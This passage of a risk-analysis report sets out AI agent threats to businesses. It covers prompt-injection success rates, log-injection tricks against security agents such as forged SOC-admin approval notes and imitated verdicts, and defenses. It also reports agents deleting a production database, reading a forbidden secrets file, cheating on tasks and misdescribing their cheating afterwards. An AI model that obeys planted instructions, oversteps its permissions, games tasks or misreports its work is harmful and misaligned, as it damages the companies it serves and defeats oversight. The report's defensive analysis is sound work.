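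Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in many of its products, 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than a real attack, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and failed attempts carried no risk of detection.

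Every successful attack came through an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers pass a request to that model when it looks like hacking, which happened with about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had thus made injection easier, and a customer can't assume that the model named on a product answers every request.

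OpenAI's rates for its GPT-5.6 models are between these extremes. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts. Direct attacks from the user succeeded against the main model in only about 0.05% of attempts. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an organization worried about outsiders. TechRepublic adds that these figures describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach.

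These results also go out of date. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September figures, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Changes in the test setup may account for some of the increase.

Good scores for a model also don't guarantee that a product built on it is safe. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

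### How often attackers try

Estimating a yearly probability also requires knowing how many attempts an agent will face, and there is much less evidence about that. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. The security vendor Check Point, cited by SmarterArticles, saw its detections of planted instructions rise about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed.

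That 1% could include many false alarms. The most accurate detector in the BrowseSafe++ tests wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages even in the format where it did best. A detector with that error rate would report more than 1% even if there were no attacks. The rise in the rate is better evidence than the rate itself, as long as Check Point's detector and customers stayed much the same.

Chen and colleagues checked more carefully for injections on live websites. They took pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and kept those that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Three models then judged each page twice, and a page counted if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an injection. They found 58,036 pages with injections, or about 150 a day.

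That was 5.3% of the 1.09 million pages they checked, but these pages were already under suspicion, so the share among ordinary pages must be far lower. Some of the injections tried only to override the user's preferences, which may do a company little harm. The original injections, used as written, succeeded on at most 4% of tasks in the tests above. Somebody who keeps revising an attack on a company's agent is a greater danger to most companies than text that happens to be on a web page.

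A company can estimate its exposure by running a detector on a sample of what its agents read and having someone check the flagged items. The number of confirmed attacks would be a minimum, because this method would miss the best-hidden ones.

### Security agents that read what attackers write

A security agent reads text written by attackers every day, while a business agent might go months without reading any. Logs record the web addresses that visitors request and the usernames they try, so an attacker can plant instructions in a log by sending a request or attempting to log in.

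In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small older model. For each combination of attack, defense and task, they planted text in 120 artificial logs depicting real types of attack. Plain orders to ignore previous instructions never got an attack labeled harmless. A forged note from a SOC administrator stating that the event was approved worked on 68% of the logs. When the model wrote summaries, text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict misled it 96% of the time.

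| Defense | Forged note: attack labeled harmless | Imitated verdict: misleading summary | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 27% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17% |
| Mark fields and remove suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Mark fields and limit the model to fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 12% |

The last defense had the best average, but against forged notes it did worse than simple marking. A SOC therefore has to test a defense on the task its agent performs. The misleading summaries were especially hard to catch. They left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so software that looks for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them.

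Forged notes can greatly increase an agent's miss rate. If an agent misses 5% of ordinary attacks and forged notes fool it 68% of the time, it will miss about 70% of the attacks that carry one. If one attack in ten carries a forged note, the agent's overall miss rate rises from 5% to 11.5%, or to 6.4% with marked fields. Newer models probably resist such notes better, but the logs in this test were short and artificial, and the model had no tools. An attacker has more to gain from fooling an agent that can also close alerts or change settings.

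A phishing agent faces the same problem, and an email gives the attacker much more room to write. Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent didn't measure this risk, but *BrowseSafe++* provides some indirect evidence. It compared models' behavior when detecting injections and when completing a task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognized it in the detection test. Since a phishing agent's task is to look for attacks, it may be harder to fool than an email assistant that runs on the same model. People writing ordinary emails also have little reason to address a security agent, so text that does so can itself be a reason to escalate.

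### What defenses achieve and what they cost

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Defenses can still make it much rarer, but most make the agent slower, more expensive or less useful.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, compared four defenses on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with three sets of attacks:

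| Defense | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 33% to 48% |
| Mark outside text and tell the model to distrust it | 15% to 19% |
| Repeat the user's request after each use of a tool | 13% to 15% |
| Run a separate detector on outside text | 3% to 4% |
| Let the agent use only tools selected for the task | 0.4% |

The last defense is to choose the agent's tools before it reads anything an outsider wrote. An agent that only needs to read a calendar then can't send mail, whatever instructions the calendar entry contains. This doesn't help when the task, such as answering an email, requires the dangerous tool. It also rules out jobs where the next step depends on what the agent reads, so it suits narrow, predictable work but is a poor fit for a general assistant.

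Detectors restrict agents less, but they raise false alarms. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 web pages a month, ten of which contain injections. At the rates in BrowseSafe++ for ordinary web code, GPT-6 Astra would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 1,430 harmless pages. The small detector trained for this task in BrowseSafe++ would flag about 135 harmless pages. It costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the leading general models. However, its training and test pages came from the same collection, so it may do worse on new kinds of attack.

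Ramakrishnan and Balaji combined a content filter, stricter instructions and a check on the model's output to defend against prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time without defenses, 41.0% with the filter, 23.4% with the filter and instructions, and 8.7% with all three. The models kept 94.3% of their performance on ordinary tasks, and the defenses wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless material. The tests used models from 2023 and attacks that didn't adapt to the defenses, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 8.7% of the time.

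Anthropic's defense against prompt injection has two layers, one that checks material before the model acts on it and one that blocks dangerous actions. In a test with 110 browser scenarios, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without the layers and none succeeded with them. The test is too small to rule out a remaining risk. If attacks could succeed in 2.7% of all such scenarios, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no success in 110. The result may also understate the risk because the attacks were developed against an older model, not against these defenses.

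In the harsher coding test, the first layer alone cut the success rate from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without it. A defense that stops most attempts is valuable against an attacker who gets only one or two, but it may do little against one who can make 200 without anyone noticing. Detecting and blocking repeated attempts is therefore part of the defense.

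Developers can also train the model to resist attacks. OpenAI used its attacking model to train GPT-5.6 and reports that this left the model's other abilities unaffected. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. However, Zorz describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Customers don't control this training, but they can ask for test results against attackers who revise their attacks.

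### A yearly probability for the email assistant

The invented company's email assistant meets all three conditions, because it reads and sends mail in 300 mailboxes. The company could count every malicious email as an attempt, but copies of one email are far from independent. It makes more sense to count campaigns, meaning separate attacks by different people or with different methods:

yearly probability of a serious loss = 1 − (1 − h × s)ᵐ

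Here m is the number of campaigns that reach the assistant in a year, h is the chance that a campaign hijacks it in at least one mailbox, and s is the chance that a hijacking leads to a serious loss. Many hijackings won't, because the attacker may find nothing valuable, the mail system may block the outgoing message, or an employee may notice in time.

Nobody has published reliable values for m or s, so these are guesses:

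| Case | Campaigns a year (m) | Chance of hijacking (h) | Chance of serious loss (s) | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 10 | 2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| High | 30 | 10% | 10% | 26% |

The middle case matches the company's first guess of 1% for losing an agent's access, but that guess also had to cover stolen credentials, so it was probably too low. The range matters more than the middle case because the company's agents stop improving its security at about 1.7%, and the low and high cases are far apart on either side of that point.

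More test results for the model would narrow only the estimate of h. The company has more control over s, which depends on what a hijacked assistant can do. If the assistant could draft messages but not send them outside the company, and this cut s by 90%, the high case would fall from 26% to about 3%.

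## Counting harm that agents do without an attacker

An agent can delete a database or publish a password without anyone hijacking it. This kind of harm has three main causes:

- **A mistaken action within the agent's permissions:** the agent misjudges what a command will do or which system it will affect, and nothing stops it.
- **A shortcut that breaks a rule:** the agent does something its instructions forbid because that helps it finish the task, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.
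- **Disclosure:** the agent passes data to people or systems that shouldn't have it.

These events are easy to leave out of an estimate because many security checklists assume an attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* makes this criticism of a guide to agent threats from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice. It makes the same criticism of all seven failure types that Microsoft added to its own list in 2026. OWASP's newer top ten, however, includes "Rogue Agents", which can drift into harmful behavior without an attacker controlling them. Cyera sells software that monitors agents and protects data, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out the gap.

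### A deleted database, a forbidden file and leaked passwords

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for Cyera, retell what happened to it in April 2026, based on reporting by the Guardian:

1. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus was supposed to work in a test environment.
2. It ran into a problem with a credential.
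3. Without asking anyone, it sent a destructive command to the company's live systems, which ran at the hosting company Railway.
4. Within nine seconds, the production database and its backups were gone.
5. Rental businesses could no longer see reservations, payments or customer records. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere, so some recent data was lost for good.

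The live systems accepted the command, so the agent had the access to run it. A credential that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the loss, however poor the model's judgement was. A recent backup that the agent couldn't reach would have reduced the loss to a short outage.

The blog post *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes an agent breaking an explicit rule. The author's colleague had told Claude, in the project's instruction file, never to read .env, a file where developers often keep a project's passwords and keys. Claude read it anyway, and its contents went to the provider's servers. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* gives a likely reason for such behavior: an agent connecting a program to an outside service opens the file to find out what the key is called. The live key is then in the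 model's input and can end up in a settings file, a test or published code. The colleague's rule was also just text in the model's input, so it couldn't block access to the file the way keeping the file on another machine would have.

In the leaked-password case, reported in *I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026), a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then collected all the variables on the computer, which are settings that programs read and can include passwords. It leaked live passwords, and its later account also listed exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The assistant had read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions. An employee warned after the first leak would probably have remembered, but an agent may start each session with no memory of the warning. In an estimate of harm, the ten sessions count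 as one incident if the company replaced the passwords once at the end, or as several if it replaced them each time and the agent leaked the new ones.

### Leaks caused by a time-saving button

Some disclosures result from the software around the model. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command on a developer's machine. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves the command in a settings file in the project folder, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Any password in the command is saved with it, and anyone can read it once the developer publishes the folder. A security specialist who writes at ironPeak published database passwords and other keys this way after approving commands with barely a glance.

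InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these settings files and another 1,160 in shared settings, saved chats and older versions of published projects. Deleting a password from the current file leaves it in those older versions, so the developer has to change the password.

Coding agents also posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organizations to public GitHub pages, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026). Some showed billing records. A search for leaked passwords could easily miss these screenshots because their text is inside an image.

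### Cyera's 188 cases

To count the harm that agents do without an attacker, Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 through May 2026. The reports came from incident databases, security news, research and discussion threads. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted them, and the research team reviewed the results by hand. The team verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved direct harm without an outside attacker.

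| Type of harm | Incidents | Share of 188 | Share of 218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 35% | 30% |
| Missing or bypassed access limits | 59 | 31% | 27% |
| Outage or physical disruption | 30 | 16% | 14% |
| Unnoticed corruption of data or results | 23 | 12% | 11% |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | 12% | 10% |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 | 10% | 9% |

The table has two sets of shares because its rows add up to 218 incidents, not 188. Some cases may appear in more than one row, or the rows may include some of the other verified cases. The study also reports 18 data-loss cases in one place but 22 exposures in another. Whichever figures are used, deletion accounts for about a third of the cases and exposure for about a tenth.

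Those are shares of what people reported, and the shares of what actually happened may be very different. A deleted database stops work and makes news, but a company can replace a leaked key quietly or never notice the leak. Halamish and Tokarev expect exposures and access problems to be heavily underreported. Several of their examples come from the public issue tracker for Claude Code, so agents whose users complain elsewhere may be underrepresented.

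Some of the cases also fit the definition only loosely. The disruptions include robotaxis that stranded passengers. One of the exposures involved 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot, but the study attributes it to a publicly accessible database. People have left databases open for decades, and this leak would have happened even if the chatbot had made no mistakes.

The collection's biggest limitation is that nobody knows how many agents were running. The study found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. If reports rose from 30 a year to 150 while the number of agents in use rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the rate of reports per agent would halve. The 188 cases therefore help a company list what could go wrong, but it can't use them to estimate the probability in its formula.

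A larger collection suggests that most failures are minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified incidents, reported by users and sorted by a language model. About 79% caused no real damage or an easily recovered loss. Another 17% took real effort to recover from, and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm. Destructive actions made up 17% of all reports, about half of deletion's share in Cyera's collection, probably because Cyera looked for cases that had harmed businesses.

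Neither collection can include harm that nobody noticed. *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports an October 2026 warning from CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, about AI agents that had accessed confidential corporate data. The warning also covers how automation can speed up the exploitation of security weaknesses, so it isn't only about agents acting without an attacker. Such access belongs in this count only if the agent was the company's own and nobody had hijacked it. But the warning is a good reason to check what agents have read, because reading leaves no visible damage.

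### Why a cheating rate is not a damage rate

Tests do have a known number of runs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

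| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom results is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself.

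A company that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash shouldn't expect damage on 62.8% of its tasks. The test measures cheating in selected scenarios, and many ordinary tasks offer no useful way to cheat. Most shortcuts also do little harm, and an agent can do serious damage by honest mistake. A rough conversion needs three more figures:

yearly loss = tasks per year × share of tasks with a harmful shortcut available × cheating rate × share of cheats that do damage × cost of the damage

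Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, one in 100 offers a harmful shortcut, and one cheat in 20 does $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is $800 a year at a cheating rate of 0.8% and $62,800 at a rate of 62.8%. The choice of model matters a great deal in this example, but the other figures are guesses, and narrower permissions could reduce two of them.

The cheating rate also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A company whose agents share their work could therefore see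 far more cheating than it would find by testing agents individually, and it should remove rejected work from the shared record.

Some tests also give agents unusual opportunities to misbehave. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test. The model tried to steal the grading criteria from the test software, an opportunity that an agent sorting invoices doesn't have.

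Measured rates can also be too low. The UK AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its security tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because that model may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST gives a similar warning about its cheating figures.

Despite these problems, the rates are useful for choosing between models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Anthropic research cited by Faisal provides some evidence for this, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A company has good reason to pick the model that cheats less if two models do its work equally well.

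### What people would have broken

People also delete databases and send files to the wrong address, so the net effect should include only the harm agents do beyond what people would have done. Figures for that extra harm are hard to find.

The closest comparison of agents with people covers leaked secrets. Docker cites GitGuardian's annual figure that code written with AI help leaked secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. But GitGuardian's comparison of Claude Code with people working alone found that the gap had closed by December 2025, so a company that used the annual figure for a current agent could overestimate the added risk. There seems to be no similar comparison for deletions or outages.

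The comparison also depends on how much work the agent does. Suppose a company's administrators make 2,000 system changes a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage, for two outages a year. An agent causes an outage once in 2,000 changes, but because it is fast and cheap, the company has it make 6,000 a year. The company now has three outages a year, even though each change is half as risky. If the additional changes are security patches, they may prevent more loss than the extra outage causes, but if they are cosmetic, the company is worse off.

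An agent's speed makes its mistakes harder to interrupt. An administrator who deletes files one folder at a time may notice the error halfway through, but the incident at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have stepped in. A fair comparison between agents and people therefore includes the size of each loss as well as the number of mistakes. Most companies can start that comparison with their own records of outages and misdirected emails from the years before they had agents.

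### Recording each event

A company can replace some of these guesses with its own data if it records every harmful event in the same way. Here is a possible entry for the invented company's email assistant:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent did, and what someone had asked it to do | Sent a confidential price list to a supplier instead of a colleague with the same surname |
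| Permission used | The credential and the access that made the action possible | An employee's token, with the right to send mail outside the company |
| Detection time | How long it took someone to notice, and how they noticed | 26 hours, when the supplier replied |
| Reversibility | Whether the company could undo the action, and how completely | Not reversible; the supplier agreed to delete the file, but the company can't check |
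| Cost | Staff time, lost business, payments and fines | $900 in staff time; effect on future prices unknown |

The permission field shows which access to remove. If the assistant rarely needs to send attachments outside the company, removing that permission would prevent the same mistake with any other file.

An agent's mistake can do more harm the longer it goes undetected. One coding agent in Cyera's collection got stuck repeating a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours. At that pace, an alert after half an hour would have limited the loss to about $700. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' live systems, and one had gone undetected for months.

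The entry should be based on logs, because an agent's own account is unreliable. AISI tested five leading models, and all of them cheated. When asked about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Logs are more dependable for now. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR relied mostly on public reports and can't rule out worse cases that companies missed or didn't disclose.

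The company also needs to count the tasks its agents complete without harm, because the public collections lack that figure. Even 3,000 tasks without a harmful event can't rule out a true rate of one in 1,000.

Suppose the invented company's agents cause $30,000 of recorded harm in a year, and its staff used to cause $18,000 a year doing the same work. The agents have added $12,000 of harm, which would reduce their estimated benefit from $20,000 a year to $8,000. The company can't learn much about the chance of losing a whole database from one year of small mistakes, so it has to estimate that chance separately, based on what each agent has permission to delete.

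## Reading breach reports for evidence of a net effect

A single company suffers too few serious breaches to learn much from its own records, so it helps to look at hundreds of others. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is the most useful starting point because it has figures on both the gains and the exposures. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the study. IBM, which sells security and AI software, sponsored it and analyzed the results. According to Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence models and applications a growing target for attackers* (2026), the survey covered 3,558 executives at 602 organizations that had all suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

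Organizations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work paid $1.93 million less per breach than those that used none, and they found and contained breaches 65 days faster, as Underhill (2026) reports in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The average breach in the study cost $4.99 million and lasted 247 days. However, more than 20% of the organizations reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026).

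A company can't put either figure straight into the expected-loss formula, because neither is a yearly probability. But it can still work out how many extra breaches would cancel the saving.

### The break-even point

Suppose an organization without these tools has f breaches a year and each costs C, so it loses f × C a year. With the tools, each breach costs s less, but the number of breaches a year changes to g. The losses are equal when:

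g × (C − s) = f × C, or g ÷ f = C ÷ (C − s)

If a breach would cost $6 million (C) and the saving per breach is $1.93 million (s), the ratio C ÷ (C − s) is 6 ÷ 4.07, or about 1.47. Breaches could then become about 47% more frequent before the extra breaches cancelled the saving. A company with a 4% yearly chance of such a breach would break even if that chance rose to about 5.9%.

IBM's report page gives the saving but not the two costs used to calculate it, so C has to be estimated, and $6 million is a reasonable value. An executive quoted by Underhill says about 36% of the organizations used the tools extensively. One in four used none, which leaves about 39% with limited use. If the limited users' costs were between those of the other two groups, the overall average of $4.99 million implies that C is between $5.7 million and $6.4 million. The break-even increase is then between 43% and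 51%.

IBM published both costs worldwide in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). For 2026, it published them for Canada in *Canada's Data Breach Costs Hit Record High as Attacks Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026), for India in *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), and for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports the Australian costs in *Australia breach costs hit AUD $4.22 million, IBM says*.

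| Sample | Cost per breach, no use | Cost per breach, extensive use | Break-even increase in breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2025 report | $5.52 million | $3.62 million | 52% |
| Canada, 2026 | CA$8.91 million | CA$5.5 million | 62% |
| Australia, 2026 | AU$5.21 million | AU$3.46 million | 51% |
| India, 2026 | INR 316 million | INR 213 million | 48% |
| Benelux, 2026 | €7.09 million | €5.45 million | 30% |

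The differences between countries probably mean little. The Benelux sample had 34 organizations, and 26% of them used no AI or automation, so the €7.09 million average for that group is based on about nine breaches.

The 47% margin can shrink quickly if agents also cause other losses. For the company with a 4% chance of a breach, saving $1.93 million per breach is worth only about $77,000 a year. If its agents caused $50,000 a year in outages and deleted files, the company would break even at a breach probability of 4.7%, an increase of 17%.

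### Every organization in the sample had a breach

The break-even point is useful only to someone who knows whether the tools make breaches more or less frequent, and IBM's study can't answer that. It left out every organization that avoided a breach. Imagine two groups of 1,000 companies, one without the tools and one with them:

| Group | Breaches in a year | Cost per breach | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
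| Without the tools | 40 | $6 million | $240 million |
| With the tools, if they halve breaches | 20 | $4.07 million | $81 million |
| With the tools, at break-even | 59 | $4.07 million | $240 million |
| With the tools, if they double breaches | 80 | $4.07 million | $326 million |

A study that interviewed only the breached companies would find the same saving of $1.93 million in all three cases.

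The tools can also change which breaches enter the average. Suppose a group of companies has ten breaches that cost $6 million each. New detection software then uncovers five small breaches that would have gone unnoticed, which cost $500,000 each. The average falls to about $4.2 million, although the total rises from $60 million to $62.5 million. Conversely, software that prevents small breaches but not large ones would raise the average cost of the remaining breaches, making the software look harmful even though it helped.

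Ponemon also leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2026 it included breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The Sears chatbot breach, which exposed 3.7 million records, would have been far too large to include. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about worst-case losses, which are the main reason to keep agents away from production systems.

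IBM acknowledged in its 2025 report that its sample was not random, so nobody can calculate margins of error. IBM also believed that the sample leaned toward organizations with more mature security programs. Each edition covers different organizations, so a change from one year to the next can reflect who took part as well as what attackers did.

### Heavy users may be better run in other ways

An organization with the money and staff to use AI throughout its security work probably also has better backups, fewer unpatched machines and a rehearsed plan for breaches. Any of these would make a breach cheaper. If these differences account for half of the $1.93 million, the break-even increase falls from 47% to 19%.

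IBM's 2025 report has some evidence that this is a serious problem. It compared breach costs at organizations with high and low levels of several practices:

| Difference between organizations | Gap in average breach cost |
|---|---|
| Few or no shortages of security skills | $1.57 million |
| Security checks built into software development | $1.13 million |
| AI or machine-learning insights | $1.05 million |
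| Software that collects and analyzes security logs | $0.92 million |

The four gaps add up to $4.67 million, more than the $4.44 million average cost of a breach that year, so they can hardly all be separate savings. Many of the same well-run organizations were probably on the cheaper side of each comparison.

IBM also estimates how far each of 30 factors, taken alone, moves the cost of a breach from the average. Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026) gives the largest reduction in the new edition as $253,805, for building security into software development. Security AI and automation was among the strongest factors but had a smaller effect. With a saving of $250,000, the break-even increase would be only about 4%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the average already includes many organizations that use the tools. But a company that plans around $1.93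 million is using the most favorable figure available.

Faster handling doesn't seem to explain the whole saving either. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average and shorter ones $4.32 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Even if the tools moved every breach from the slower group to the faster one, the average cost would fall by only $1.33 million, leaving $600,000 of the saving unexplained. In India, heavy users identified breaches 61 days sooner than organizations with no such tools, and their breaches cost a third less, even though they took 81 days to contain them, six days longer.

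Some of the saving may well be real, since agents made analysts faster in the randomized trials of alert triage. But nobody has shown experimentally how minutes saved on single alerts add up to a saving of 65 days.

### The saving is older than most agents

"AI and automation" covers much more than agents. It can include machine learning that flags unusual logins or a fixed script that disconnects an infected laptop. Many organizations had both long before language models could use tools.

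The two latest editions suggest that these older tools, or the better management that goes with them, account for much of the saving. For breaches from March 2024 to February 2025, IBM found that heavy users saved $1.9 million and 80 days. A year later the saving was $1.93 million and 65 days. Meanwhile, Sophos cites a report by the security vendor BeyondTrust that the number of active agents at enterprises grew 466.7% within a year. If agents were producing most of the benefit, the saving should have grown with them. But it could have stayed flat for another reason, such as attackers becoming faster, so this is only weak evidence against agents being the main cause.

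In the 2026 study, half of the breached organizations had agents in their SOCs. According to Cycode, the most common uses were threat hunting (56%), response (54%) and containment (53%), while only 18% used agents to find and manage software flaws. Accounts of the study don't make clear whether that is 18% of all the organizations or of those with agents, which would be about 9% overall. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls flaw management the task agents are best suited to. On either reading of the 18%, too few organizations used agents to manage flaws for the $1.93 million to measure what those agents achieve.

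Comparing organizations with and without agents would be much more useful than comparing them by level of "AI and automation". The comparison would still need to separate agents that only summarize alerts from those that can lock accounts.

### Breaches aimed at AI, and missing access controls

The share of organizations reporting an attack on their AI models or applications rose from 13% to 21% in a year, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The firm calls these events incidents, while IBM's announcement calls them breaches. The difference matters because an organization could have had a minor AI incident and an unrelated breach in the same year. The category also includes attacks on AI systems that aren't agents. In model inversion, for example, an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, even if the model can't take any action.

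A company that knew its yearly chance of having any breach could multiply it by the 21% to get a rough yearly chance of a breach aimed at its AI. If its chance of any breach were 4%, the result would be about 0.8%, close to the invented company's guess of 1% for losing an agent's access. If it were 8%, the result would be about 1.7%, the point at which that company's agents stop improving its security. The match is partly luck, because the 21% describes companies with all kinds of AI systems and doesn't cover every way of losing an agent's access.

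Many of the causes were familiar. Compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (interfaces that programs use to exchange data) accounted for 27%, and badly configured cloud systems for another 27%. Breaches involving prompt injection were among the most expensive, averaging $5.89 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

IBM also found that 92% of the organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on AI. By itself, this percentage proves little, because controls might be just as rare everywhere else. Across the whole sample, however, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data. In a sample of 602, that works out roughly as follows:

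| Access controls on AI | Organizations | With an AI-related breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| No | 361 | 116 | 32% |

On these figures, organizations without controls were about eight times as likely to report an AI-related breach. The true effect of the controls is probably smaller. The two survey questions may have used different definitions of the controls, and a company that has just had a breach is more likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper". Organizations with good controls on AI may also be more careful about everything else. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the Drift theft, where narrower permissions limited what the attackers could read.

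In IBM's 2025 report, AI and machine-learning insights lowered the cost of a breach by $223,503, while adopting AI tools raised it by $193,511. The difference of about $30,000 isn't a valid net saving, because IBM estimated each factor on its own and both apply only after a breach has happened.

### Verizon's evidence on staff who use AI

Verizon's 2026 report draws on a far larger collection, with more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). It includes findings on unpatched flaws and data on employees who send company information to AI services.

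Verizon's report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, "authorized or not", according to a sentence quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Verizon's announcement misleadingly states that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. The report also found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. If that share is the same among regular users, about 30% of employees regularly used AI at work through an account their employer didn't control.

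Unapproved AI was also the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data from data-loss-prevention software, which flags sensitive material as it leaves a company. Its share had quadrupled in a year, and employees submitted source code more often than any other kind of data. A flagged upload isn't necessarily a breach, since the code may go no further than the AI provider. It also usually involves a person pasting text into a chatbot rather than an agent acting alone. This evidence is therefore most useful for estimating the risk a company would face if it banned agents.

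IBM found a similar rise. Incidents involving unapproved AI affected 43% of the breached organizations it studied, up from 20%, and breaches with such an incident cost $5.39 million on average, as Baker Donelson reports. Unapproved AI again includes chatbots as well as agents.

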